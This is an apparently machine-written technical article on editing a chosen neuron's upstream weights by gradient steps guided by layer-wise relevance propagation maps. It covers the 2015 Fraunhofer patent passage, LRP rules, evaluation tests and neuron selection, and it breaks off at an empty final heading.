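# Changing a chosen neuron's output by gradient edits to its upstream weights, guided by relevance maps

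## What the procedure is and where it was described

A gradient edit to a neuron's upstream weights is a lasting change to a trained neural network that raises or lowers that neuron's output on a given input. One version uses a relevance map to choose the neuron. A relevance map shows how much each element of an input, such as each pixel of an image, contributes to the network's output.

Sebastian Bach, Wojciech Samek, Klaus-Robert Müller, Alexander Binder and Grégoire Montavon described this version in a patent application of 20 March 2015. The applicants were the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German research organisation, and the Technical University of Berlin. Most of the application concerns the relevance map and the method for computing it, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The edit takes up one paragraph, on page 61 of the international publication WO 2016/150472, *Relevance Score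 Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks* (2016). No published test of the exact procedure has been found, so any assessment of it relies on the mathematics of the step and on experiments with related edits.

### Neurons, weights and gradients

A neural network consists of many simple computing units, the neurons, and of connections between them, each with a number attached, its weight. A neuron multiplies every input by the weight on its connection, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function g. In the notation of the patent application, neuron j outputs

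xⱼ = g(Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ),

where the xᵢ are the values that reach it, wᵢⱼ the weights and bⱼ the bias. The number xⱼ is the neuron's activation for that input. A common choice of g is the ReLU function (short for "rectified linear unit"), g(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive sums as they are and turns negative ones into zero.

Values flow through the network in one direction, from the pixels to the prediction. A neuron's upstream neurons are those that feed into it, directly or through other neurons, and its downstream neurons are those its activation reaches. Its upstream weights are the weights on its own inputs and on the inputs of all its upstream neurons.

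A ReLU neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −0.3, and a bias of 0.1 has an activation of 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8. A gradient is a list of rates of change, and this neuron has two that are easy to confuse. The gradient of the activation with respect to the inputs is (0.5, −0.3), which equals the weights, and the gradient with respect to the weights is (2, 1), which equals the inputs. Following the input gradient changes only the picture, while following the weight gradient changes the network that processes this picture and every later one. The chain rule extends the weight gradient to connections further upstream.

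Relevance differs from both gradients. In its simplest form, LRP divides a neuron's output among its inputs in proportion to each input times its weight (here 1.0 and −0.3), so relevance measures how much each input contributed, not how sensitive the output is to that input.

### The passage on page 61

The paragraph comes late in a long list of uses for relevance scores. The inventors proposed compressing the relevant scenes of a video less than the rest, aiming a second, sharper microscope measurement at a relevant spot, and drawing a security guard's attention to part of a surveillance picture. They then described "training improvement for predictions made on videos".

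The procedure starts with a video, whose items may be single frames, groups of frames or regions within frames. A program gives each item a relevance score, then runs a segmentation algorithm to find connected parts of the video with a high average score. The inventors suggested using a quantile or a generalised mean as the average, and a threshold to pick the highest-scoring regions. They also allowed averaging absolute values, which would find regions that count strongly for or against the network's output. They said the items could also be individual pixels, which lets the method work on a still image. A connected part of the input found this way is called a relevance region, and the image or video on which the program computes the edit is called the target input.

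Next the program selects a neuron that has the relevance region among its direct or indirect inputs. This is the chosen neuron. The program then tries to "increase the network output or the square of the network output", or else to decrease the network output, by changing the chosen neuron's upstream weights. As an example of how to do so, the inventors proposed computing the gradient of the neuron's output, for the target input, with respect to those weights, and updating the weights by "the gradient times a stepsize constant". In symbols, with a for the activation, w for any of the weights and η for the step size,

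w ← w + η · ∂a/∂w.

For the two-input neuron above and a step size of 0.1, the weights go from 0.5 and −0.3 to 0.7 and −0.2. The activation on the same input rises from 0.8 to 1.3.

### What the passage leaves open

The inventors wanted to change the network's output, but the gradient they named is that of the chosen neuron's output, and raising a neuron's activation does not always raise the network's output. Suppose the two-input neuron feeds the output through a weight of −2. Its contribution goes from −1.6 before the edit to −2.6 after it, so raising the neuron's activation lowers the network's output by 1. Taking the gradient of the network's output with respect to the same weights would fix this. For the weights on the chosen neuron's own inputs, the fix only rescales the step and, where needed, reverses its sign, because those weights affect the output only through that neuron. Weights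 further upstream usually feed other neurons as well, so for them the two gradients can point in quite different directions. The mismatch between aim and method disappears only if the chosen neuron is the output neuron. The wording allows that choice, which makes the procedure plain gradient ascent on the prediction.

Raising the square of the output serves another aim. The application gives the example of a network that outputs +1 for "shark" and −1 for "no shark". Raising the square pushes such an output further from zero on whichever side it already lies, which makes it more definite but not more accurate. The procedure never uses the correct answer, so on a video that the network has misjudged, a step that raises the output may reinforce the mistake.

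The inventors did not specify a step size, a number of steps or a stopping rule. A ReLU activation has no upper limit, so repeated steps could keep raising it indefinitely. Lowering the activation requires subtracting the gradient instead of adding it, which the passage does not say. The passage mentions only weights, so it is unclear whether the biases may change.

The relevance map helps to select the neuron but is not used to calculate the gradient, which covers all the upstream weights, including those on connections from parts of the image with no relevance. The map does little to narrow the choice of neurons, because most neurons deep in a network receive some indirect input from most of the image.

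The passage also includes no safeguard against changing the neuron's output on other inputs. In the two-input example, the input values 1 and 3 give a sum of −0.3 with the original weights, which ReLU turns into zero. With the edited weights the sum is 0.2, so the neuron becomes active on these values, even though they weren't used to compute the edit. Such side effects are the main technical difficulty with the procedure. The application demonstrates relevance maps on handwritten digits and on a network for 1,000 classes of photographs, but the paragraph on the edit includes no experiment.

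### Claims and grants

The US version of the application, *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks* (Bach, Samek and colleagues, 2018, number 2018/0018553), has 35 claims, none of which includes the gradient edit. A patent protects what its claims define, and its description often contains other ideas. Claims 1 to 27 cover an apparatus that computes relevance scores. Claims 28 to 32 cover systems that use the scores to control compression, display or further measurement, or to highlight a region. Claims 34 and 35 restate the basic invention as a method and as a storage medium.

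Only claim 33 concerns changes to a network. It covers a system that scores many inputs, adds up the relevance that each neuron receives across them, finds the part of the network where relevance concentrates, and optimises the network "depending on the portion of increased relevance". The inventors' example, on pages 62 and 63 of the international publication, is leaving out connections to make the network smaller. On a plain reading, claim 33 covers a different operation from the page-61 edit, which works from one input and looks for a region of that input.

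Patent offices outside the United States have granted the application. The European Patent Office's entry for *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Network* (2021) lists grants in Russia (2019), Canada, South Korea and Japan (2020), Europe (2021), China (2022) and Brazil (2023), but only the published application for the United States. Applicants often amend claims during examination, so the granted claims may differ from those in the US text. The abstracts of the European patent and the Russian one, *Relevancy Assessment for Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), which has 35 claims, describe only the backward redistribution of relevance. An abstract does not define a patent's scope, so these do not show whether any granted claim covers the edit.

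### Reasons for such an edit, and the alternatives

The most obvious reason to edit a neuron this way is to correct a network that gets right answers from the wrong cue. For example, a classifier might label photographs "boat" mainly because they show water, and then fail on a boat on a trailer. In Fraunhofer's *A Look Inside Neural Networks*, Samek argued that an AI system's solution strategy has to be correct as well as its result. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *XAI Beyond Visualization*, his group at the Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin is developing ways to make networks unlearn particular prediction strategies and to suppress unwanted features inside them. An engineer with the same purpose could use the page-61 edit to lower the output of a neuron that responds to water, or the opposite edit to strengthen a useful but weak detector, such as a neuron that responds to hulls. A researcher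 might also change a neuron's output to find out what the neuron does, by watching which predictions change.

In each case, a person has to make a judgement that the map can't provide. High relevance on the water means that the network relied on the water, but someone who knows about boats has to decide whether that reliance is a fault. The procedure can raise or lower a neuron's output, but it has no rule for choosing which to do.

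The usual remedy would be ordinary fine-tuning, which continues a network's training on new examples. Fine-tuning also takes gradient steps on weights, but it follows the gradient of a loss, a measure of how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, usually over many examples, and it may change any weight in the network. The page-61 edit needs only one input and no correct answers, and it leaves every weight downstream of the chosen neuron unchanged. It therefore takes little compute, but it lacks the check that fine-tuning gets from its other examples. The inventors also suggested using relevance more conventionally, by cutting out the high-relevance segments of images and adding them to a classifier's training data.

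Pruning removes neurons or connections. Fraunhofer HHI uses LRP to find and prune the components that matter little, which makes a network more efficient and can adapt it to a new domain without further training and with little reference data. A pruned neuron contributes nothing on any input, so pruning cannot strengthen a detector or weaken it by half, while a gradient edit can in principle do either. Some methods combine pruning with training. Lecture slides from Fraunhofer HHI (2024) outline one by Ede and colleagues against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill when a network learns a new one. The steps are to identify the subnetwork relevant to the old task, prune the model, then freeze and train on the next task. The page-61 passage has no freezing step.

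Another alternative is run-time steering, in which a program overwrites or shifts an activation while the network processes an input and leaves the weights unchanged. Someone who only wants to know what a neuron does will normally prefer steering, because it can set the activation to an exact value and its effect ends when the program stops intervening. However, the program has to run every time the effect is wanted. An activation edit makes a lasting change to upstream weights, so it needs no such program. But it can only change the activation indirectly, through weights that also process every other input, and undoing it requires a stored copy of the old weights.

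### The search for a published test

The nearest published proposal is in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Explainable Recommendations* (2018), a paper on product recommendation. Like the patent passage, it proposes using LRP maps to decide how to change a network's weights, but the method involves no chosen neuron and no gradient step on a single activation. The paper's future work section outlines an outer training loop in which the network makes predictions on validation data, LRP marks the pixels behind them, and the convolutional layers are reconfigured to give those regions more weight. This work was already under way at the time, but the paper reports no results from it.

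The more recent *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also links neurons to regions. It runs LRP twice, once from the output to find how relevant each neuron in a layer is, and once from a single neuron back to the input to find which objects that neuron depends on. This connects a neuron to a region more exactly than the test on page 61 does, and the paper uses it for diagnosis.

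*Beyond Explaining* (2022), a survey by Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues of techniques that use explanations to improve models, is a likely place for the inventors to have mentioned any follow-up to their suggestion. Three of its four authors are inventors on the patent (Lapuschkin appears as Sebastian Bach in the US application). According to *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024), it sorts the techniques by whether they modify the data, the loss, the gradient or the model. The page-61 edit would probably count as a change to the model. Weber and colleagues concluded from their own experiments on toy and realistic problems that such methods can bring significant benefits but need care, because success varies with the model, the dataset and the explanation method. This caution is relevant to the page-61 edit because a different explanation method may mark a different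 region and lead to a different neuron.

No test of the procedure has come to light, but one could still exist. The patent database Patsnap counts 21 later documents that cite the Chinese member of the patent family, Fraunhofer's *Relevance score assignment for artificial neural network* (2018). One of those documents, or unpublished industrial work, could include a test.

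## Computing the relevance map and marking out regions

Computing a relevance map takes one backward pass through the trained network, after a forward pass that stores every activation. The backward pass treats the output value as the total relevance, divides it among the neurons of the last hidden layer, divides their shares among the neurons of the layer below, and continues down to the pixels. For a classifier, the starting value is normally the score of the predicted class before the softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that the pass can also start from another class, such as the correct one when the network was wrong. The choice matters for repairing a mistake because the two starting points may highlight different regions.

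### The basic rule and conservation

Suppose neuron j already has a relevance Rⱼ. Input i contributed xᵢwᵢⱼ to the neuron's sum zⱼ = Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ, and it receives the same fraction of the neuron's relevance. An input that feeds several neurons adds up its shares from all of them:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

This is the basic rule, or LRP-0. Without biases, the fractions at each neuron add up to one, so every layer holds the same total relevance and the pixel scores add up to the output. A bias also receives a share of the relevance, so the equality is only approximate in most real networks.

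Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, made this conservation property the defining constraint of LRP. They also warned that it does not guarantee that the map is unique or meaningful. Their counterexample divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The scores still sum to the output, but every input gets the output's sign, so an input that lowered a positive output looks like evidence for it.

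### A small network

The following network has two inputs, two layers of two neurons, one output and no biases:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(0.25·x1 + 1.5·x2)
n1 = ReLU(h1 + 0.5·h2)
n2 = ReLU(−h1 + h2)
y = n1 + n2

For the input x = (2, 1), the activations are h1 = 1, h2 = 2, n1 = 2 and n2 = 1, and the output is y = 3.

The output is the sum of n1 and n2, so n1 starts with a relevance of 2 and n2 with 1. Neuron n1 received 1 from h1 and 0.5 × 2 = 1 from h2, so its relevance splits evenly, 1 to each. Neuron n2 received −1 from h1 and 2 from h2, which add up to its relevance of 1, so h1 gets −1 and h2 gets 2. The totals are R(h1) = 1 − 1 = 0 and R(h2) = 1 + 2 = 3. Neuron h2 received 0.5 from x1 and 1.5 from x2, so a quarter of its relevance goes to x1 and three quarters to x2. Since h1 has no relevance to pass on, R(x1) = 0.75 and R(x2) = 2.25. This makes x2 the high-relevance input, although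 its value is half that of x1.

h1 gets a zero even though it is active, because it raises n1 by 1 and lowers n2 by 1, and the two effects cancel in y.

In a ReLU network without biases, LRP-0 gives the same scores as multiplying each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. Near (2, 1) the output equals 0.375·x1 + 2.25·x2, and at that point the two terms are again 0.75 and 2.25.

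### What the other rules repair

LRP-0 divides by zⱼ, which causes trouble when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 received 10 and −9.9, the rule hands 100 to one input and −99 to the other. The epsilon rule (LRP-ε) adds a small constant to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ.

With ε = 1, the two inputs get relevances of about 9.1 and −9. Relevance is then no longer conserved, because the constant absorbs some of it, about nine tenths in this example.

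LRP-0 maps can also be noisy, because LRP-0 closely follows the gradient, which in deep networks can differ sharply between almost identical inputs. The gamma rule (LRP-γ) favours positive weights by replacing each weight wᵢⱼ with wᵢⱼ + γ·max(0, wᵢⱼ) in both the numerator and the denominator. Positive contributions then outweigh negative ones, which shrinks the large opposing scores that make a map noisy.

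The alpha-beta rule (LRP-αβ) handles positive and negative contributions separately. Writing zᵢⱼ for xᵢwᵢⱼ, and + and − for the positive and negative parts,

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1.

The terms summed in each denominator cannot cancel, so the scores stay bounded without a stabilising constant. The user decides how much negative evidence counts. (The 2015 paper writes the same rule with the sign of β reversed, so it has a plus sign before β and requires α + β = 1.) With α = 1 and β = 0, negative contributions drop out. LRP-γ approaches this setting as γ grows.

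On the small network the rules give these scores:

| Rule, in every layer | R(h1) | R(h2) | R(x1) | R(x2) | R(x1) + R(x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1 | 0.04 | 2.68 | 0.71 | 1.88 | 2.59 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 1.47 | 1.53 | 3 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Every row uses the same network and input, but x2 stands out under LRP-0 and ties with x1 under the alpha-beta rule. They tie because x2 lowers h1, and a rule that ignores negative contributions assigns all of h1's relevance to x1.

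In practice, users mix the rules. Samek and colleagues use LRP-0 only at the very top of an image network, LRP-ε in the fully connected layers, and LRP-γ or LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers below, where the separate effect of each pixel is hard to determine. The lowest layer needs its own rule because pixel values may be negative. They found LRP-αβ with α = 1, β = 0 somewhat unselective on typical image classifiers, though it worked very well for pruning and for one network that answers questions about pictures. If map quality can be measured, they suggest trying several combinations of rules and keeping the best.

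### From pixel scores to a region

A colour pixel has one score per channel, and these are added to give one score per pixel. The patent application allows three inputs to the segmentation algorithm: the scores, a colour map made from them, or an overlay that takes its brightness from the original picture and its hue from the scores. Segmenting the overlay lets object edges influence the region borders, so a region is more likely to coincide with a hull or a wheel. Segmenting the scores alone produces regions that follow the relevance, even across several objects.

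Each region then needs a single number. The generalised mean in *Relevance Score Assignment for Artificial Neural Networks* is

M_p = ((1/N) · Σᵢ Rᵢᵖ)^(1/p),

where N is the number of pixels in the region. With p = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and a larger p gives more weight to the strongest pixels. Three invented regions of four pixels each show how much depends on this choice:

| Pixel scores | Mean | Median | M_p with p = 2 | Mean of absolute scores |
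|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5, −5, 5, −5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

With a threshold of 2.5, the mean and the median select only the uniform region, the absolute mean selects the uniform and mixed regions, and p = 2 selects all three. Squaring also removes the signs, so choosing an even p means using unsigned scores, even if the user did not intend to. The application does not recommend a value of p, a quantile or a threshold.

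The choice between signed and absolute scores depends on whether evidence against the output should count as relevant. When Bach and colleagues decomposed the decisions of an aeroplane classifier (a bag-of-words model, not a neural network), the plane's tail consistently received negative scores, while blue sky seemed to contribute to the classification. An absolute map would mark the tail as highly relevant, and someone who then strengthened a tail detector to raise the aeroplane score might lower it instead.

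*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) applies LRP to transformers that classify brain recordings. It ranks electrode channels by signed relevance for a single prediction, and by absolute relevance for maps aggregated over many decisions in different classes, since a channel may count for one class and against another. Signed scores suit the page-61 edit better because it works from one input and has a stated direction.

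### Extending LRP to transformers

The basic rule does not fit some operations in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image), and its attention layers pass information between them. Each attention layer computes a table of attention weights A by applying a softmax to products of activations, then multiplies A by a table of values V to get the output O = A·V. Both A and V are computed from the input, so the rule has no fixed weights with which to divide the relevance.

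Early attempts to apply LRP to transformers reused the standard rules or left out parts of the network. Ali and colleagues (2022) stopped the flow of relevance through the softmax and treated the scaling factor in the normalisation layers as a constant. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of this approach applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and omitted the feed-forward blocks. This is a serious gap when choosing a neuron to edit, because the feed-forward blocks contain ordinary neurons with weights and activations.

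Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived a rule for each of the awkward operations. In the product A·V, each individual term AⱼᵢVᵢₚ passes half of its relevance to the attention weight and half to the value. Normalisation layers pass relevance through unchanged. The obvious alternative, a linear approximation of the layer at the current input, would lose nearly all the relevance to a hidden bias term. For a softmax with inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ, the rule is

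Rᵢ(input) = xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ),

where the Rs on the right are the relevances of the softmax outputs. With inputs 1 and 0, the outputs are about 0.73 and 0.27. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the larger output, its input receives 1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.27, the other input receives nothing, and the remaining 0.73 goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss on the ground that a softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so the inputs cannot account for the whole output.

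The method assigns relevance to the neurons inside the network in the same backward pass. The number of passes does not grow with the number of tokens, whereas a method that masks tokens one at a time needs a forward pass for each. The rules are still being revised. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proposes positional attribution, which assigns relevance to a token's position, as the missing part of LRP for transformers.

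### Randomisation tests

A relevance map can look convincing and still have little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and comparing the maps before and after. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. A map that reflects what the network learned should change when that learning is removed. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass, hardly did.

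Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, gave a mathematical reason for such failures and argued that LRP has the same problem. With α = 1 and β = 0, LRP's backward step through a layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. They proved that a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, that is, a column vector times a row vector. The column vector determines the map's pattern, and the relevance passed back from later layers affects only its overall strength. Maps for "boat" and "car" on the same photograph would then mark the same region.

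The small network shows the start of this effect. Under α = 1, β = 0, relevance at h1 goes entirely to x1, while relevance at h2 splits 25 to 75 between x1 and x2. One layer up, relevance at n1 splits 62.5 to 37.5 and relevance at n2 splits 25 to 75. The difference in x1's share has fallen from 75 percentage points to 37.5, and more layers of this kind would shrink it further. LRP-0 behaves differently because its negative shares keep the patterns distinct.

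If the last layer is changed so that the output is y = n1 − n2, the output at (2, 1) is 1 and x2 now counts strongly against it. LRP-0 reflects this, with scores of 3.75 for x1 and −2.75 for x2, but the alpha-beta rule gives 0.625 and 0.375, close to the even split it gave before.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replied that such tests mislead when used to rank methods. A map of pure noise scores highly because it changes completely each time it is recomputed. The paper also showed that randomising the upper layers preserves the sizes of the activations below them. A channel with a large activation will probably still contribute strongly to the randomised network's output, so a correct map should keep some resemblance to the original. Randomisation tests also ranked methods differently from tests that alter the input and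 measure the effect on the output.

All five inventors named on the patent co-wrote this reply, so they were defending their own method, but their argument about noise holds regardless. It does not affect the algebra of Sixt and colleagues. A map computed through many layers with α = 1, β = 0 is still a poor basis for an edit that must distinguish between classes. A simple precaution is to compute the map for two classes and check whether the regions differ.

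### Deletion tests and the newest evaluations

The more common way to test a map is to remove the most relevant parts of the input and watch how fast the output falls. Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from most to least relevant and from least to most relevant, and measured the area between the two curves, where a larger area means a more faithful map. On the image transformer ViT-B-16, their method scored 6.19, compared with 0.80 for input times gradient and 0.01 for random relevance values. The earlier method of Ali and colleagues scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule, but 6.06 with the gamma rule in the linear layers. On this network, the choice between epsilon and gamma mattered far more than the new treatment of attention. When the language model LLaMA 2-7b predicted the next word of Wikipedia text, the new method scored 10.93 and the earlier one 7.85. The new method's developers ran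 these tests themselves, and they acknowledge that deletion creates unnatural inputs and that the result depends on what replaces the deleted part.

Later work by others also favours LRP on this kind of test. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) makes maps robust to small changes in the image. In its tests with input-layer maps, LRP and a method named RISE caused the steepest first drop in a ResNet-18 image classifier's class confidence. With final-layer maps, most methods flipped the prediction at the first deletion, including some that located the object poorly. The paper attributes this to the grid-like shape of those maps, which disrupts the picture without identifying the right region. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) found LRP the most faithful of the methods it compared on every gene-activity model it tested. But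 it used the same evaluation to choose the LRP rules for each model, which gave LRP an advantage over methods with nothing to tune.

In the small network, a deletion test can disagree sharply with the map. Setting x2 to zero lowers y from 3 to 2.25, and so does setting x1 to zero, although LRP-0 gives x2 three times the relevance. Once x2 falls below 0.6, n2 switches off, and y rises slightly as x2 falls further. The map is exact for small changes. Cutting x2 by a tenth lowers y by 0.225, and cutting x1 by a tenth lowers it by 0.075. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines the same disagreement in large models. Leave-one-out means deleting one input element at a time.

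A relevance map may be faithful to one intervention and not to another. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions, and the network's training must have included inputs altered in this way. Ordinary deletion tests usually fail the second condition. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that common measures rank the same pair of explanations differently. These measures include comprehensiveness (the drop after removing the top features), sufficiency (the drop when only those features remain) and infidelity (the error in predicting the output's response to changes). Conservation does not help settle such disagreements because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, a method that satisfies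 completeness (the requirement that scores add up to the change in output) trivially passes a test of completeness.

None of these evaluations changes a neuron, as an edit would. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) comes closest, but it tests two other attribution methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, rather than LRP. It scored 116 internal features of a language model, then steered each one at run time and measured the effect. The scores correlated weakly with the size of the effect (about 0.26 to 0.28) and not significantly with its direction. Nobody appears to have run this test on LRP. If LRP scores behave similarly, a map could help to find neurons that matter but not to decide whether to raise or lower them.

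### What an unreliable map does to an edit

The gradient step does not use the relevance map, so it raises or lowers a badly chosen neuron's activation just as effectively. The mistake shows up only in the network's output or on other inputs.

Suppose an engineer wants to raise y in the small network and computes the map with α = 1, β = 0. Both inputs get a relevance of 1.5, and the engineer takes x1 as the region. Under this rule h1 passes all its relevance to x1, so h1 seems like the natural neuron to strengthen. But raising h1's activation from 1 to 1.1 raises n1 and lowers n2 by 0.1 each, and y stays at 3. The same increase in h2 would have raised y by 0.15. LRP-0 gives h1 a relevance of zero, so using it would have given the engineer a reason not to choose h1.

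The damage can be worse in a real classifier. If the map misses the water in a picture of a boat and marks the hull instead, an engineer who trusts it may weaken the hull detector and leave the network more dependent on the water than before. A wrong map may also do no harm, because the patent's connection test is loose. Both h1 and h2 receive input from x1 and x2, so both neurons pass the test whichever input the map marks. The more a program relies on relevance to choose the neuron, the more the edit depends on the map being right. Before editing, an engineer can compare maps from several rules and slightly change the candidate neuron's activation at run time to see which way the output moves; for h1, it would not have moved.

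## Choosing the neuron to change

Once the program has marked a relevance region, the page-61 procedure requires choosing a neuron to change. The inventors suggested only one criterion, the connection test, which a neuron passes if the region is among its direct or indirect inputs. An engineer can check this from the network's wiring without running the network.

Before an activation edit, an engineer also needs to know whether the region drives the neuron on the target input, whether the neuron drives the output, and whether changing the neuron would move the output in the intended direction. A neuron can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the others.

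### Where the connection test narrows the choice

The pixels that can affect a neuron make up its receptive field. In a convolutional network, a neuron in the first layer receives input from one small patch of the picture. With a 5×5 filter, as *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) explains, the patch is 5×5 pixels in all three colours. Deeper neurons see more, because each of their inputs already covers a patch. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a paper on medical image reconstruction, gives a recurrence for the width r of the field:

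rₗ₋₁ = sₗ·rₗ + (kₗ − sₗ),

where kₗ is the filter width in layer l and sₗ is the stride, the distance the filter moves between positions. The calculation starts with r = 1 at the neuron and works back to the picture. Three 3×3 layers with stride 1 give widths of 3, 5 and 7, which matches the 7×7 field in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021). In the reconstruction network, the field is 49 pixels wide at depth 1, 143 at depth 2 and 331 at depth 3. At depth 4 it exceeds 640 pixels, and every pixel of the image can affect every other.

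VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, takes 224×224-pixel images as input. By the recurrence, its neurons have receptive fields of 3×3 pixels in the first layer and 196×196 in the last convolutional layer. For a 20×20-pixel relevance region in the middle of the image, 484 of the 50,176 positions in the first layer (just under 1%) pass the connection test. In the last convolutional layer, all 14×14 positions pass, as does every neuron in the fully connected layers above.

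Even in the early layers, the test narrows the choice less than it appears to from these numbers. It selects only by position, so the neurons of all 64 filters pass at any position that passes. A convolutional layer also uses the same filter weights at every position, so an edit aimed at one neuron changes the filter's other neurons too, even those at the opposite corner of the picture.

In an image transformer, each attention layer lets every patch use information from every other patch, so nearly every neuron after the first attention layer passes the test. In most language models, attention reaches back only to earlier tokens, so the test still excludes neurons at positions before the region. But the feed-forward weights are the same at every token position, so the test again does little to narrow down which weights will change.

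### How strongly the region drives the neuron

*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that influence on a neuron follows a Gaussian curve across its receptive field, strongest at the centre and falling quickly, so only a fraction of the field matters much. With common random initialisations, this area can start small and grow during training. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* measures it by summing the gradient of a neuron's activation with respect to each pixel over many images.

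An average over many images can't settle whether a region drives a neuron in one particular picture. For that, the engineer can run LRP backwards from the neuron instead of from the network's output. In the small network of the previous section, with the input (2, 1), both n1 and n2 receive x2 through h1 and h2, so both pass the connection test. Starting from each neuron in turn, LRP-0 divides their activations as follows:

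- n1 = 2 consists of 2.25 from x1 and −0.25 from x2.
- n2 = 1 consists of −1.5 from x1 and 2.5 from x2.

The high-relevance input x2 raises n2 and slightly lowers n1. Setting x2 to zero confirms this, as n1 rises from 2 to 2.25 and n2 falls from 1 to 0. The score of 2.5 overstates n2's fall because a ReLU neuron's output can't go below zero.

### Relevance that passes through a neuron

A selector works better if it combines the neuron's relevance for the output with the region's relevance for the neuron. Ranking neurons only by their relevance for the output (2 for n1, 1 for n2) would select n1, whose activation x2 lowers.

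*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this for game-playing agents. For each neuron k in the last hidden layer and each object in the picture, such as the paddle in Pong, it computes

Rₖ · Σₚ Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾,

where Rₖ is the neuron's relevance for the output and Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾ the relevance of pixel p for the neuron, summed over the object's pixels. It keeps only the neurons that together hold 90% of the layer's relevance, then adds up their products, because its aim is to measure attention to objects. To choose a neuron, an engineer would leave out this last sum and compare the products.

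If the second pass starts with a total of 1, each product is the part of the region's relevance that passes through that neuron. For x2, the products are 2 × (−0.125) = −0.25 through n1 and 1 × 2.5 = 2.5 through n2, which add up to x2's relevance of 2.25.

Concept relevance propagation (CRP), described in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022), obtains the same kind of number in one masked pass. It propagates relevance down from the output for a class, sets the relevance of all but the chosen channels of a hidden layer to zero, and continues to the pixels. A channel is the set of neurons that apply one filter at different positions. When one channel is chosen, the resulting map shows which parts of the picture contribute to the class output through that channel, and the sum over the map is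 the channel's contribution.

For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, an ordinary relevance map marked the bird's head without showing which features counted. CRP linked the head to two channels, one for red spots and one for black eyes, and most of the upper body to two channels for dots. A user can also pick a patch of the picture and rank the channels by their total relevance inside it. This does what the page-61 connection test was meant to do, but also measures strength. Samek and Lapuschkin, two of the patent's inventors, helped develop CRP. The developers labelled the channels by interpreting example images, and a channel may respond to several unrelated things.

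More recent work uses CRP in other fields. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a network that reads DNA sequences, computing how relevant each filter is for a cell type and then mapping which bases contribute to the prediction through that filter. For language models, *Latent Feature Attribution*, a page in the LXT software library's documentation, suggests using neuron relevance to help find "knowledge neurons", which specialise in some piece of knowledge, and activating them to steer the model's text.

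Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, traced the relevance of image regions through VGG-16 on 200 annotated photographs of cats and dogs. Heads received roughly two and a half times as much relevance per pixel as bodies, and most of the channels carrying that relevance differed between the two regions. Relevance can therefore distinguish neurons that the connection test treats alike.

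However, their accounting uses propagation rules with no negative shares, which can't show that a region lowers a neuron's output. In the small network, the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives x2 a relevance of 1.5, with 0.75 passing through each of n1 and n2. The two neurons therefore tie, although x2 drives only one of them.

### Activation times gradient, and integrated gradients

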